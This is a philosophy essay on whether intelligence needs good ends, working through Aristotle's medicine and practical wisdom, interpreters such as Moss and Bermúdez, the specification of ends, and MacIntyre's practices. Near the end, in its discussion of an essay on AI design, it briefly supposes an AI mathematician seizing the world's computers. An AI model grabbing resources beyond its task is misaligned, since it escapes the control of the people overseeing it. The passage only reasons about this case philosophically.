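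Baker distinguishes three ways a doctor can use the art of medicine. A doctor who heals uses it properly. A doctor who uses it to produce something that is neither health nor disease, such as pleasure or supposed beauty, uses it incidentally. A doctor who makes a patient ill uses it contrary to its nature, even if the patient wants to be ill and would be better off that way.

This reading explains a remark in *Nicomachean Ethics* III.3 that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, which is puzzling because doctors can ask themselves whether to treat someone. Baker and Grgić both take Aristotle to mean that they don't ask this *as doctors*. Grgić concludes that medicine is not equally a capacity to cause health and to cause disease, because doctors can cause disease only because they are able to cause health.

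On the other reading, medical knowledge is neutral between its possible uses. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) presents a version in which a rational capacity is simply knowledge of two opposites, and desire is a separate source of movement. The paper quotes Ross's comment that the results differ because the desire is to cure in one case and to kill in the other. Health still comes first, but only in definition. It is a single condition, the right balance of elements in the body, whereas the countless ways of lacking it have only that lack in common.

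Aristotle's remarks about deliberate mistakes also fit the neutral reading. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that in an art it is better to err willingly than unwillingly. A doctor who gives the wrong dose on purpose may know medicine perfectly, while one who does so by accident may not know the right dose.

Disease is defined by reference to health, but that is not enough to establish Baker's reading. Crookedness is a departure from straightness, and someone who knows what a straight line is can recognise a crooked one, but nobody concludes that geometry is for making lines straight. Baker has a better argument in the passage from the *Eudemian Ethics* where Aristotle says that causing disease goes against the nature of the art. Baker's view is therefore well supported as an interpretation of Aristotle. Whether Aristotle was right is less clear, because a modern reader might accept his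 account of how disease is defined and still regard medicine as a body of knowledge with no purpose of its own.

For the pharmacologist, however, the two readings have much the same result. Baker says that possessing the art doesn't imply an intention to heal, or to use the art at all. If medicine is directed at health, the pharmacologist possesses an art that has an end without personally having an end.

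The readings differ more over what counts as *using* a rational capacity. According to *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, scholars including Charlotte Witt, Stephen Makin and Jonathan Beere take medicine to be a capacity to bring about contrary results. On that view, exercising it means healing or harming, which requires a desire. The paper holds instead that people exercise medical knowledge when they contemplate what health or disease is, and that treating a patient also involves desire and deliberation. If so, the pharmacologist might exercise medical knowledge just by thinking about fevers, without any desire to change anything.

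Desire might still belong to the capacity in one way. Aristotle says that people with a rational capacity act when they desire what the capacity is for, so his description of how the capacity works already mentions desire. This causes no problem if the pharmacologist happens to want nothing today, or even never wants anything. It is harder to explain if the pharmacologist is *incapable* of wanting, because a capacity to heal whenever one wishes would then be one its owner could never use. We could naturally say that such a being knows what would cure a fever but lacks the ability to cure one. That conclusion would limit the neutral view of practical ability, but not of theoretical knowledge.

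Aristotle thought that some good conditions of a person work differently from medicine. In *Nicomachean Ethics* V.1, which Grgić quotes, he says that the same science or capacity is for opposites but a disposition is not. Health makes people walk only in a healthy way, and justice similarly leads only to just actions. Grgić argues that knowledge and desire cannot be separated in a virtue, as they can in an art. A friendly person who raises an arm in greeting does not have a skill of greeting and a separate desire that puts it to use.

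If intelligence is like medicine, a person could have it without any particular end, and perhaps without any end at all, whereas if it is like justice, it comes with the right ends. Aristotle classes practical wisdom with the virtues because he thinks that in practical wisdom, unlike in an art, a deliberate mistake is worse than an accidental one.

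## Cleverness, practical wisdom and what sets the ends

The remark about deliberate mistakes comes from *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.5, where Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from craft. The end of a craft is the thing it makes, as a house is the end of building. Practical wisdom is about action, and in Ross's translation Aristotle says that "good action itself is its end". Someone who chooses to act badly therefore fails at practical wisdom itself.

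Practical wisdom also covers more than any craft does. Doctors deliberate well about health and trainers about strength, but people with practical wisdom deliberate well about "the good life in general". Aristotle's example is the Athenian statesman Pericles, who people thought could see what was good for himself and for others. Aristotle adds that we sometimes call people practically wise in a limited respect, but only when they have calculated well for a good end.

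### Cleverness and the "eye of the soul"

In VI.12 Aristotle says that cleverness (*deinotes*), the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, deserves praise if the goal is noble. If the goal is bad, it is *panourgia*, literally a readiness to do anything, which Ross translates as "mere smartness". Juan Piñeros Glasscock points out in *Reason in Action in Aristotle* that *deinotes* was an unflattering word at the time and usually described people who got their way by deceit. In a surviving court speech, the speaker asks his hearers to attribute any point he makes well to truthfulness, not *deinotes*. Aristotle uses the word for the ability without implying deceit, so a doctor and a poisoner can be equally clever.

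Practical wisdom is not the same thing as cleverness, he says, but nobody has it without cleverness. A kind person whose plans always fail is therefore not practically wise. He then argues that practical wisdom also requires goodness:

1. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise of the form "the end, or what is best, is such and such".
2. The truth about what is best is evident only to a good person, because vice distorts people's view and deceives them about it.
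3. Nobody whom vice has deceived about what is best is practically wise.
4. So nobody can be practically wise without being good.

Aristotle leaves the third step unstated, but it is hard to dispute if practical wisdom is about the good life in general. The second step is controversial. In VI.5 he explains how vice might have this effect. Pleasure and pain ruin judgements about what to do, because someone they have corrupted no longer sees what to aim at in acting. They do not ruin every judgement, since a drunkard can still see that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles.

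On this account, vice does not damage theoretical intelligence. Aristotle says in VI.7 that people credit Thales and Anaxagoras with philosophic wisdom but not practical wisdom, because those thinkers did not know what was to their own advantage. In VI.8 he adds that young people can become good mathematicians but lack the experience that practical wisdom requires.

Aristotle's own account of weak-willed people, who know what they ought to pursue and fail to pursue it, raises a difficulty for the second step. He says they keep the right starting point, yet they are not virtuous. De Sousa (2024), in *Practical Reason and its role in determining the ends of action*, proposes that full virtue is necessary only for aiming at fine ends *for their own sakes*. A weak-willed person could then aim at something fine, such as repaying a debt, without aiming at it for its own sake. This makes Aristotle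 consistent but weakens the argument. If people who fall short of virtue can have the right end, then goodness is necessary for holding the right answer about ends in a certain way, but not for having the answer at all.

Translators also differ over Aristotle's remark that the "eye of the soul" does not reach its developed state without virtue, and the difference affects how much he is claiming about cleverness. F. H. Peters, in *Book 6*, identifies this eye with cleverness and writes that the power does not attain "its perfect development" without moral virtue. That suggests that the poisoner has a stunted form of the doctor's ability. In Piñeros Glasscock's translation, the state of practical wisdom does not *arise* in this eye without virtue, so the poisoner lacks practical wisdom but may be fully clever. This version fits better with Aristotle's definition of cleverness, which mentions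 only setting a target and hitting it.

### Correct calculation and good deliberation

Aristotle treats deliberation similarly in VI.9. A clever bad person will work out how to get what he wants, and get it, so in one sense he will have deliberated correctly. But he will have got himself "a great evil", and people consider good deliberation a good thing. Aristotle therefore reserves the term "good deliberation" for deliberation that tends to attain what is good.

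Good deliberation must also reach its good result by sound reasoning. A doctor who mistakes one disease for another may happen to prescribe the right drug, but has not deliberated well. Aristotle says that someone who takes a very long time over a decision another person reaches quickly has not deliberated well either.

Aristotle's reason for excluding a clever villain such as the poisoner is weaker here than in VI.12. Here he argues that "good deliberation" is a term of praise, which shows at most that the poisoner does not deserve it. In VI.12 he makes the more ambitious claim that the poisoner has a false belief about what is best.

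Aristotle therefore answers the question of whether intelligence needs good ends differently for cleverness and for practical wisdom. He denies the true-good claim for cleverness, since a bad person can be as clever as a good one. He could accept Bostrom's thesis about intelligence and final goals if "intelligence" meant cleverness. A clever person does not need to have a target either, since a person can have an ability without using it. For practical wisdom, Aristotle affirms the true-good claim in a stricter form than the claim requires, because he holds that bad ends rule out any practical wisdom, not just full practical wisdom.

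He goes further in VI.13 and says that anyone who has practical wisdom has all the virtues of character. A single vice therefore rules out practical wisdom, even in a poisoner who is brave, generous and temperate. This is hard to believe, because people seem able to judge well about money and badly about danger. Aristotle accepts that people can have some natural good qualities without others, as when someone is born brave but not gentle. He says only that the virtues in the strict sense can't be had separately, because they all depend on the same practical wisdom.

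A defender of the neutral view could accept this account and say that "practical wisdom" is just a name for cleverness combined with good ends. Aristotle's best reply is that the poisoner is wrong about what is best, and that being wrong is a failure of thought. But a false belief is not always a sign of poor intelligence. An ancient astronomer who thought that the sun circled the earth may have reasoned from the available evidence as well as any modern astronomer. The poisoner's false premise counts against the poisoner's intelligence only if intelligence should have supplied the true one, so it matters where the first premise of practical reasoning comes from.

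### Aquinas on general and particular principles

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, argues in his *Summa theologiae* (I-II, q. 58, a. 5) that people can have the intellectual virtues of wisdom, science and art without the moral virtues. The exception is prudence, his term for practical wisdom, which he counts as an intellectual virtue that does require them.

His explanation is that prudence is right reason about particular actions and so depends on two kinds of principle. Some are general, such as that one should not do evil, and people grasp these by natural understanding or learn them from a practical science. Others are about particular ends. General knowledge is not enough for these, because a strong desire can make something seem good in the moment even though it conflicts with the person's general beliefs. A thief may agree that stealing is wrong and still think it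 good to take this purse now. Moral virtue corrects this by ordering a person's desires, so that judging rightly about ends becomes second nature.

Art is different, according to Aquinas, because a craftsman's desires do not affect how its principles appear to him. A shipwright working out how to keep a hull watertight would see the same answer whether he hoped the ship would arrive or sink. Aquinas adds that prudence has to judge and command as well as deliberate, and that the passions can interfere with judging and commanding.

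So Aquinas thinks that intelligence alone can grasp what is good in general, but not reliably in particular cases. This is easier to believe than Aristotle's claim that what is best is evident only to good people, since many wrongdoers can recite the rules they break. It also makes the poisoner's mistake smaller, because a poisoner might know that murder is wrong and fail only in applying this knowledge. But the account assumes that everyone naturally grasps some true general principles about good and evil, and a sceptic about such truths would reject this.

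Virtue also depends on practical wisdom. In VI.13 Aristotle says that children and wild animals have natural dispositions towards courage and the other virtues, but that without reason these are harmful, just as a strong body without sight may fall heavily. Aquinas, in article 4 of the same question, uses the example of a blind horse, which hurts itself more the faster it runs. Someone who is naturally generous but lacks judgement might give the rent money to a swindler.

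Aristotle can hold that full virtue and practical wisdom require each other and still explain how a person acquires them, because both have imperfect forms. He says that natural virtue is related to full virtue as cleverness is to practical wisdom. A person can begin with some natural virtue and some cleverness, and each can improve the other. Aristotle also thinks Socrates was half right to call the virtues forms of knowledge, because they involve reason but are not themselves knowledge.

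### Does character set the ends?

Aristotle seems to say directly where ends come from at VI.12, 1144a7–9, where he writes that virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom makes right "the things towards" the goal, which most translators render as "the means". He says much the same at the end of VI.13. If virtue of character is a trained condition of feeling and desire, and it alone provides the ends, then we cannot find out what is good through intelligence alone.

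Interpreters have disagreed about this sentence since the nineteenth century. Jessica Moss, its best-known recent interpreter, takes it at face value and holds that character sets the ends and reason works out how to reach them. Gao (2021), in *Aristotle on the Role of Practical Intellect in Determining the Ends*, summarises her argument in three steps:

1. Having virtue of character is just a matter of having had the right habituation.
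2. Right habituation by itself determines the ends that a virtuous person pursues.
3. So virtue of character by itself determines those ends.

Moss thinks that habituation, or training through repeated action, works on the part of the soul that does not reason. If parents make a child share food until the child enjoys sharing, then sharing appears good to the child before the child has any argument for it. Moss attributes this appearance to *phantasia*, the capacity by which things can appear to an animal even when it is not perceiving them. She calls the view "practical empiricism" because it holds that all our ideas of what is good come originally from perception.

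The passage that best supports Moss, and states her view very plainly, is in *Eudemian Ethics* II.11, which Bermúdez's *Can reason establish the goals of action?* discusses at length. Aristotle asks whether virtue produces the goal or the things towards it. He answers that it produces the goal, because there is no argument or reasoning about the goal and we have to assume it, as a geometer assumes a hypothesis. He argues that either virtue or reason must be responsible for whatever is correct in action, and since reason is not responsible for the correctness of the goal, virtue must be.

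Moss does not think that this makes Aristotle a Humean. On her reading, Aristotle thinks people want their ends because they find them good, and finding something good through *phantasia* is a kind of cognition, though not reasoning. The poisoner's mistake would then be more like colour-blindness than bad arithmetic. It would count as a failure of intelligence if "intelligence" covers how things appear to us as well as what we do with those appearances.

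*Nicomachean Ethics* I.13 is the hardest passage for Moss. Aristotle says that the non-rational part of the soul can listen to reason and obey it, as a child listens to a father. Bermúdez objects that if character fixes the ends and reason can only serve them, reason seems to be the part that obeys. Moss can reply that reason still gives instructions about means, but a father who could tell his children only how to get what they already wanted would have little authority.

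Gao attacks the first step of Moss's argument, which Moss supports with a remark in II.1 that nature fits us to receive the virtues and habit makes us perfect. In X.9, however, Aristotle compares a well-trained student's soul to soil ready for seed and says the student's character has "a kinship to virtue", which is not yet virtue. He also says that his inquiry aims to make people good, though he intends it for listeners who already have good habits. If habits were sufficient, these listeners would gain nothing from it. Gao concludes that they still need to learn what generosity is and why generous actions are good, and that this is knowledge about ends.

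This is a strong objection to the claim that habituation is sufficient for virtue. It is weaker against Moss's conclusion, because a person might understand an end better without changing it. For example, a generous man who learns why generosity is good may go on helping the same people as before. Moss says that reason "merely makes explicit what is already contained in the appearance".

Moss's view has more difficulty explaining how people come to know ends that hardly anyone learns by habit. Aristotle argues in Book X that the happiest life is one of contemplation, and *Phronesis and Contemplation* (2021) asks how a practically wise person could know this if Moss is right. Upbringing may teach a child to enjoy sharing and telling the truth, but it is less obvious how it would teach anyone that the best life is spent contemplating.

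### Does reason set them?

The best passage for interpreters who give reason a part in setting ends is the last sentence of VI.9. Aristotle says there that good deliberation is correctness about what leads to the end, "of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension" in Ross's translation. If "which" refers to the end, then practical wisdom, a virtue of the part of us that reasons, grasps the end itself.

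Bermúdez mentions two ways to avoid this conclusion. The Greek pronoun could refer to what leads to the end rather than to the end itself. Or, as Moss suggests, the word for "apprehension" might mean only recognising that one is working towards a given end. Both readings are possible, so the sentence is good evidence for reason's role but cannot settle the dispute.

Terence Irwin and John McDowell hold that character provides only a vague end, such as living well, and that reason works out what living well consists in. The passage from the *Eudemian Ethics* that most supports Moss also counts most against them. Bermúdez reports that McDowell thinks Aristotle risks obscuring his own view with such statements. Irwin calls them "at least misleading" and says that Aristotle is wrong to deny that there is reasoning about the first principles of ethics. Irwin may be right philosophically, but an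 interpretation has a serious problem if it implies that Aristotle misdescribed his own theory several times.

Bermúdez also doubts that the ends that character provides are so vague. Aristotle's examples of starting points include health, wealth and pleasure, which are definite enough to guide someone. Aristotle compares starting points with the hypotheses of geometry, and a geometer could prove nothing from hypotheses with hardly any content. The objection is fair for wealth but weaker for living well, because someone who has learned to value honesty and kindness still has to decide what to tell a dying friend.

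John Cooper avoids the conflict by accepting that nobody deliberates about the ultimate end. He argues that virtuous people know it by *nous*, a direct intellectual grasp that rests on no reasons. People can defend this knowledge by dialectic, which argues from common observations and respected opinions, much as Aristotle does in Book I. VI.11 gives Cooper's view some support. Aristotle says there that intuitive reason grasps particular facts, and that these are the starting points for apprehending the end. Aristotle also advises readers to listen to older people even when they cannot prove what they say, "because experience has given them an eye".

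It is less clear that this grasp is independent of character. Cooper himself thinks people first acquire their view of the good through habituation. Bermúdez therefore argues that dialectic explains *why* something is good only to those whose upbringing has already taught them *that* it is good. A poisoner with the wrong upbringing could follow every argument in Book I and remain unmoved.

Gösta Grönroos has proposed that intelligence itself inclines people towards the good. According to Bermúdez, Grönroos argues that wish, the rational kind of desire, naturally aims at the real human good, even in people who misunderstand what that good is. Aristotle says in *Eudemian Ethics* II.10 that wish is by nature for the good, and for the bad only contrary to nature. If Grönroos is right, the poisoner wishes for a truly good life and is mistaken only about what such a life is.

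Grönroos attributes the mistaken idea to bad reasoning, so better reasoning might correct it. Bermúdez replies that for Aristotle the idea comes from habituation, and that Aristotle says in the *Politics* that children have wishes from birth, before they can reason. This is a good answer to the claim that reason supplies the *content* of wish. It does not disprove a natural pull towards the good, but that pull is of little help to people who have no way of discovering that they are pursuing the wrong things.

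### Reason at one remove

Bermúdez thinks Aristotle clearly believed both that character sets the ends and that reason should rule. On this reading, Moss's opponents neglect the first belief and Moss neglects the second. Bermúdez proposes "indirect intellectualism", the view that reason cannot set an end directly but can change the character that sets it.

Suppose a timid woman decides she ought to be braver. Her decision does not make danger look worth facing, but she can make herself speak at one public meeting and then another, and after some months speaking up may start to seem worthwhile for its own sake. If it does, her reasoning has changed her ends through her habits. The best passages for this view are I.13, on the part of the soul that listens to reason, and the many places where Aristotle says that people become just by doing just actions.

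The obvious problem is that the woman already wanted to be braver. Someone without that wish would not begin the training, and Aristotle says in X.9 that most people live by their passions and do not listen to argument. Bermúdez recognises that this passage counts most against his view, so he adds a second condition, that reason can shape a person's character only if others have cared for that character since early childhood.

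The addition makes the proposal plausible as an account of Aristotle, who wanted laws to regulate upbringing. But the same question then arises about the parents and lawmakers. They can train a child towards good ends only if their own ends are good, and those ends also depend on how they were brought up. Reason may improve the training a little in each generation, but it always works on ends that somebody already has.

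### Carrying out a decision

Piñeros Glasscock rejects an assumption that all these interpreters share, that the sentence in VI.12 assigns the choice of ends to one capacity and the choice of means to another. For comparison, saying that the amygdala regulates fear while the hypothalamus regulates hunger gives each part of the brain a distinctive job, but it does not imply that either works alone.

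A few lines later Aristotle says, in the same kind of sentence, that virtue makes the *choice* right. If such sentences meant that virtue alone was responsible, practical wisdom would contribute nothing to making a choice right. But Aristotle says at the end of VI.13 that no choice is right without practical wisdom. This is a good argument because it relies on Aristotle's own usage in two consecutive chapters.

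Piñeros Glasscock also asks why the sentence is there. VI.12 begins with a puzzle about whether practical wisdom is any use. Good people seem not to need it, since they already act well. Other people could ask someone who has it what to do, just as patients get well by following a doctor's orders without studying medicine. Relying on someone else's advice in this way would be reasonable if practical wisdom only found the means to good ends.

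Piñeros Glasscock answers that practical wisdom also carries out the decision. For example, a woman whose brother has lost his job might decide, after weeks of thought, to offer him money, though he is too proud to accept it. She still has to find the right moment, choose her words and respond to his first refusal, and she may realise only while talking to him that it would be better to take him out to lunch. The passage that best supports this reading is 1144a20–22, where Aristotle says that doing what is *for the sake of* the choice belongs to a capacity other than virtue. He immediately introduces cleverness as the power to do such things and succeed.

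Skill in execution cannot fully solve the puzzle, because a surgeon also needs medical knowledge to carry out a decision to operate. Piñeros Glasscock adds that someone who perfectly imitates the sounds of a Spanish speaker has not spoken Spanish, because the sounds do not express any knowledge of the language. Similarly, a man who helps his sister only because a wise friend told him to has done a generous thing but has not acted generously. A patient who takes the right pill on a doctor's orders, by contrast, gets just as well as a doctor would.

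Aristotle's remark in VII.10 that a clever person can be weak-willed is the hardest text for this reading. If cleverness is the power to carry out decisions, it is puzzling how a clever person could fail to carry one out. Piñeros Glasscock replies that the person may abandon the decision too easily, or may use cleverness for a rival aim, like a man who resolves to end an affair and then skilfully arranges the next meeting. The second reply is convincing, since Aristotle says in VI.9 that weak-willed people can calculate how to get what they want.

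If Piñeros Glasscock is right, virtue and practical wisdom set ends jointly. A child's natural kindness becomes a definite aim only when the child learns to see what kindness requires in different situations, which takes reason in part. Piñeros Glasscock also argues that the dispute about whether Aristotle agreed with Hume depends on an assumption Aristotle did not share, that reason directly affects only the mind and affects action indirectly. For Aristotle, skilfully repairing a watch would itself be an exercise of reason, just as calculating is.

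On this view, mature practical intelligence already includes good character, which changes the question of whether intelligence can reach the good by itself. But we can still ask that question about cleverness, which does not include good character, and here the rival interpretations matter less than they seem to. Bermúdez observes that Aristotle never describes a vicious person who becomes good through philosophy or any other kind of reasoning. As far as Aristotle tells us, becoming cleverer would make a poisoner better at poisoning without improving his character.

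## How reasoning can reach ends and not only means

Even when character sets a person's ends, it may leave them so vague that the person still has most of the thinking to do. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that we deliberate "not about ends but about how to achieve ends", which seems to leave no room for such thinking. But the Greek translated as "how to achieve ends" is looser and literally means "the things toward the ends", a phrase he also uses when he says that virtue makes the goal right.

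Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, pointed out that a thing can be "toward" an end in two ways. It can be an instrument, as a drug is for relieving pain, or it can be a constituent of the end, so that anyone who has it has already achieved the end at least in part.

Suppose a sixty-year-old nurse wants a good retirement. Saving money every month is a means to it, and she would happily stop if she won the lottery. But she can't work out how much to save until she has decided what a good retirement would be. She has always imagined a cottage by the sea. When she thinks it through, she realizes that the cottage is four hours from her grandchildren, that she would miss being useful to people, and that she mainly remembers the sea for the swimming. So she settles on a flat near her daughter, two mornings a week at a hospice, and a daily swim in the town pool. Her savings will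 help bring about a good retirement, but the grandchildren, the hospice and the swimming will be part of it.

Public projects can be just as vague at the start. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, describes Aramis, a French transport system on which the government and its contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without stops or changes. A commuter might have wanted this built, but the idea was still too vague for anyone to ask a supplier to bid on a part. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, make the same point about success in a career and loyalty to friends. Until people know what these ends require, they can't look for means to them or rank possible outcomes.

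Aurel Kolnai argued in the early 1960s, in "Deliberation Is of Ends", that people do deliberate about ends. According to Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*, Kolnai's examples include buying an encyclopaedia and taking a holiday, and he placed broader "themes" or "interests" behind such ends.

Cammack doubts that Aristotle meant this. If "the things toward the end" include deciding what the end is, then deliberating about them means deliberating about the end, and Aristotle's contrast disappears. Cammack also notes that Aristotle describes his inquiry into happiness with verbs meaning "consider", "search for" or "define", and never with the verb for "deliberate", which he keeps for choices within our power, such as which drug to give or where to pitch camp. On Cammack's reading, nature gives human beings the end of living well, so we do not choose it, but we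 can still reason about what it involves. Majithia (2006), in *Function, Intuition and Ends in Aristotle's Ethics*, also denies that we deliberate about ends, and holds that we grasp them by wishing, a kind of rational intuition that resembles seeing.

The evidence about verbs is strong, and Wiggins probably reads too much into the phrase. But the nurse was reasoning on either interpretation. If Cammack is right, Aristotle would say that she was defining her end rather than deliberating about it.

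### Specifying and revising ends

Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specification as a relation between two ends or norms, distinct from both deducing a case from a rule and finding means. Deduction needs a premise that holds without exception, but hardly anyone who accepts "be loyal to your friends" thinks that every act of loyalty is right. Someone whose friend asks for a false alibi might therefore settle on "be loyal to your friends, but don't lie to the police for them". The new end is a more definite version of the old one, not a logical consequence of it or a means to it.

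There are countless ways to make an end more definite, so Richardson has to explain why some are better than others. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he argues that a person should choose the version that fits best with all of their ends. He draws on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom to explain how someone could recognise that version.

Richardson also thinks that people can rationally revise what they want for its own sake. Garver gives two examples in a review of Richardson's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*. A student who wants to be a doctor learns more about a doctor's life and decides that law school looks better. Someone else wants national security, thinks about how to contribute, and comes to want to act courageously for its own sake. The student is a poor example, since she may have wanted a respected profession all along and found a better one.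 The second example is more convincing because courage has become a new final end.

Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century moral philosopher, held that nobody can choose rationally between different ends without a common measure of their value. Richardson replies that people are often surest of concrete judgements. The nurse is more certain that she wants to see her grandchildren than she is of any theory of retirement, so she can reasonably reject a theory that implies she shouldn't bother. On this view, deliberation ends when the person decides to stop, and she need not reach an ultimate principle first. This matches how people decide, but they can also stop at the wrong point. Garver remarks that Richardson shows how to deliberate about final ends without saying what they are.

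### Making, doing and practices

Aristotle's distinction between making and doing helps to explain another difference between the nurse's swimming and her savings. The end of making is a product, while the end of doing is acting well itself. One way to tell them apart is to imagine getting the result without the activity. Someone who only wants a house loses nothing if one appears overnight, but a man who wants to comfort his grieving brother can't have a machine do it for him, even if his brother would feel better.

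Making something can also be part of acting well. In *Human Life, Action and Ethics*, Elizabeth Anscombe discusses Aristotle's remark in VI.2 that a maker's product is not his end without qualification, because he makes it for the sake of something further, and that the desire involved in a decision is to do well. A carpenter who builds a ramp for a disabled neighbour wants the ramp to hold, but he also wants to be a good neighbour, and building it is part of being one.

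In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre drew a related distinction between the internal and external goods of a practice. A practice is a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming or physics. Its internal goods are those people can get only by taking part in it or in something like it, and can recognise only through experience of it. Money and fame are external goods, since there are always other ways to get them. MacIntyre imagines a child who plays chess only to win sweets. She has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. Once she comes to enjoy the analysis and imagination that the game demands, cheating would defeat her own purpose.

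Standards of this kind can also give people reasons unrelated to winning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* mentions a squash player whose opponent's head is between the racquet and the ball. Hitting the opponent would win the point, but the player has a reason to stop and replay it.

In *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009), Talbot Brewer argues that most philosophers wrongly treat all action as an attempt to bring about a state of affairs pictured in advance. In what he calls dialectical activities, people come to understand the activity and what is good about it by doing it, and this growing understanding is part of the activity. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his main examples are friendship and love, conversation, free inquiry, and the creation and appreciation of art.

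The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Brewer in which two friends take a motorcycle trip to Las Vegas and, a few years later, shop together for gardening supplies. They had no plan that led from one to the other. Perhaps the way the trip went wrong made them rethink what they were doing together. The nurse could finish specifying her retirement before it started, but friends keep discovering what is good about their friendship for as long as it lasts.

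Brewer's opponents can say that the friends simply wanted one thing at thirty and another at forty. He would answer that this leaves out what makes it one friendship, and that people who really treated their friends this way would have poor friendships. This is plausible for close friendships, but less so for the many easy ones in which nobody thinks about what the friendship means. *Dialectical Activity, Ritual, and Value* (2014) raises a related doubt about ritual, which can deepen people's presence to one another in a way Brewer's account cannot adequately recognise. For example, a family may say the same words at a grave every year and value doing so without coming to understand the words any better.

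### Promoting mathematics mathematically

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay on human reasoning and AI design, borrows MacIntyre's idea of a practice and draws the bolder conclusion that rational people do not have goals. It argues that they instead act from practices, which it defines as networks of actions, dispositions, standards and resources that develop and promote themselves.

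The argument starts from a puzzle about flourishing. Suppose two friends have a heart-to-heart talk. If the talk is good only in itself, it becomes a kind of ceremony, but friends talk to grow closer. If it is good only for its results, it is hard to say where the good of friendship is, since talks like this were supposed to be part of it. The essay concludes that the friends are aiming to take part well in something that continues, rather than at a separate result or an isolated act.

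Its main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao recognises many merits, such as elegance and rigour, but thinks the very best work is also part of a larger story and leads to more good mathematics of many kinds. Someone who accepts this account will try to advance mathematics by doing it well rather than by bribing referees. The essay's general formula is "promote x x-ingly", so an honest person, for example, promotes honesty honestly.

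The formula works in practice only if doing x well usually leads to more of x. This is usually true of mathematics, but the essay gives an exception. If a billionaire promised to give mathematics 100 billion dollars if the mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the most useful piece of mathematics would be that long division, which is not excellent mathematics.

For virtues such as kindness, the essay suggests a way to balance present and future. In symbols, an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

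U(*a*) = f(kindness of *a*) + g(expected total kindness of the agent's later actions, given *a*),

where both f and g have upper limits and the limit on g is tighter. Suppose, to pick numbers, that f ranges from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 2. An act that gives up 6 points of present kindness can never be worth it, because the future can add at most 2. An act that gives up half a point might be.

The essay also makes a claim about how people should reason about what they value. Defenders of research in quantum physics often mention the technology that came from it, without meaning that the research is valuable only for that reason. The essay treats this usefulness as evidence that the research is a fruitful part of a larger whole and worth caring about for itself, though a means–end thinker may suspect that its defenders value it only as a means. The essay describes quite well how people argue,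 but usefulness is weak evidence that something is valuable for its own sake. Money helps people get almost every other good, and many of those goods help people earn money, yet few would conclude that money is worth having for its own sake.

The essay's denial of goals is also narrow, because it uses "goal" to mean, roughly, an outcome whose value hardly depends on what the agent does to bring it about. Aristotle counts some activities as ends too, so a mathematician who works for the sake of doing mathematics well has an end, even if no result would complete her work. The essay is therefore consistent with the some-end claim. It is also consistent with the orthogonality thesis, because it allows that agents who simply maximise outcomes may be a natural type too.

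### Is there always a hidden goal?

An economist might say that the mathematician is still maximising something, though something complicated. This is formally correct. The essay concedes in its notes that one can rewrite any policy as a utility function, and the formula for kindness is already a utility function.

The concession barely weakens the essay's argument. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, if we infer people's preferences solely from what they do, we can interpret virtually any choice as an attempt to maximise utility. Maximising utility is then no longer a standard of good reasoning, because nobody could fail to meet it. We also wouldn't learn how the mathematician thinks from this redescription.

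Pursuing a goal, in the essay's sense, still differs from acting from a practice. A person whose goal is the total amount of kindness will commit one act of serious cruelty in exchange for enough future kindness, but a person who follows the formula will refuse.

People seem more mixed by this test than the essay suggests. Most mathematicians would surely want Lurie to do the long division and would think it absurd to refuse. That is ordinary means–end reasoning about the future of their subject, and it is not irrational. The essay makes a good case that much rational action is not the pursuit of a separate outcome, but it does not show that rational people have no goals.

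The boundary of a practice is also hard to draw, as the essay acknowledges in its example of an AI mathematician. Such a system might not seize the world's computers, because doing so is not doing mathematics. But a human mathematician also picks up a pen, takes the bus to the office and perhaps buys amphetamines, and it is unclear which of these count as doing mathematics. The essay answers that people also need practices for supporting other practices, and should carry these out kindly and honestly. The restraint then comes from kindness and honesty, not from devotion to mathematics.

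### Cruel and pointless practices

A practice can have the structure that the Gradient essay describes without being good. In a blood feud, each family has its own idea of an honourable killing. The old teach the young, and the killers acquire a finer sense of insult and revenge. Every successful revenge provokes another, so the families promote vengeance by acting vengefully. The essay acknowledges that some forms of "anti-excellence" also promote themselves.

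It does add that excellence in a practice must go together with many smaller qualities that seem valuable in themselves, as good mathematics goes with clear and elegant proofs. But a feud also develops loyalty, courage and patience. Someone could reply that these are not really valuable when they serve murder. That may well be true, but nobody could reach that judgement about murder from the structure of the practice.

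MacIntyre accepted that there might be evil practices. Brewer has a stronger defence, because he requires people to gain a deeper understanding of what is good about the activity, and if nothing is good about a feud, they have no such good to understand. This excludes the feud from dialectical activities, but it doesn't help the families recognise that they are deceived, since a growing delusion could feel to them just like growing insight.

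Pointless practices fit the pattern even more easily. Collectors of bus tickets could develop exacting standards, discover new subtleties and attract new collectors. We might think they were wasting their time, but we could not show it by finding a mistake in how they judge tickets. A guild of poisoners could likewise have internal goods and refined standards. MacIntyre, Brewer and The Gradient's essay explain how ends can be part of intelligent activity, but they do not establish that those ends must be good.

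### Do new ends come only from old ones?

When the nurse gave up the cottage, she appealed to other things she wanted. Richardson likewise judges a specification by how well it fits the person's other ends. Followers of Hume can accept much of this. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that a Humean can criticise a desire for leisure if it would frustrate professional success that matters more to the person. Specification therefore goes well beyond choosing instruments, but it has to start from something the person already wants, so the pharmacologist who wants nothing could not do it.

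Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defends the view that means can be more or less rational but ends cannot. He says that, roughly, a person cares about something if she would be pleased on picturing it fully and vividly, so he can redescribe many apparent changes of mind. If the nurse spends a wet week in the cottage and finds the prospect of living there dreary, she may have discovered that she never really cared about living there, rather than revised an end.

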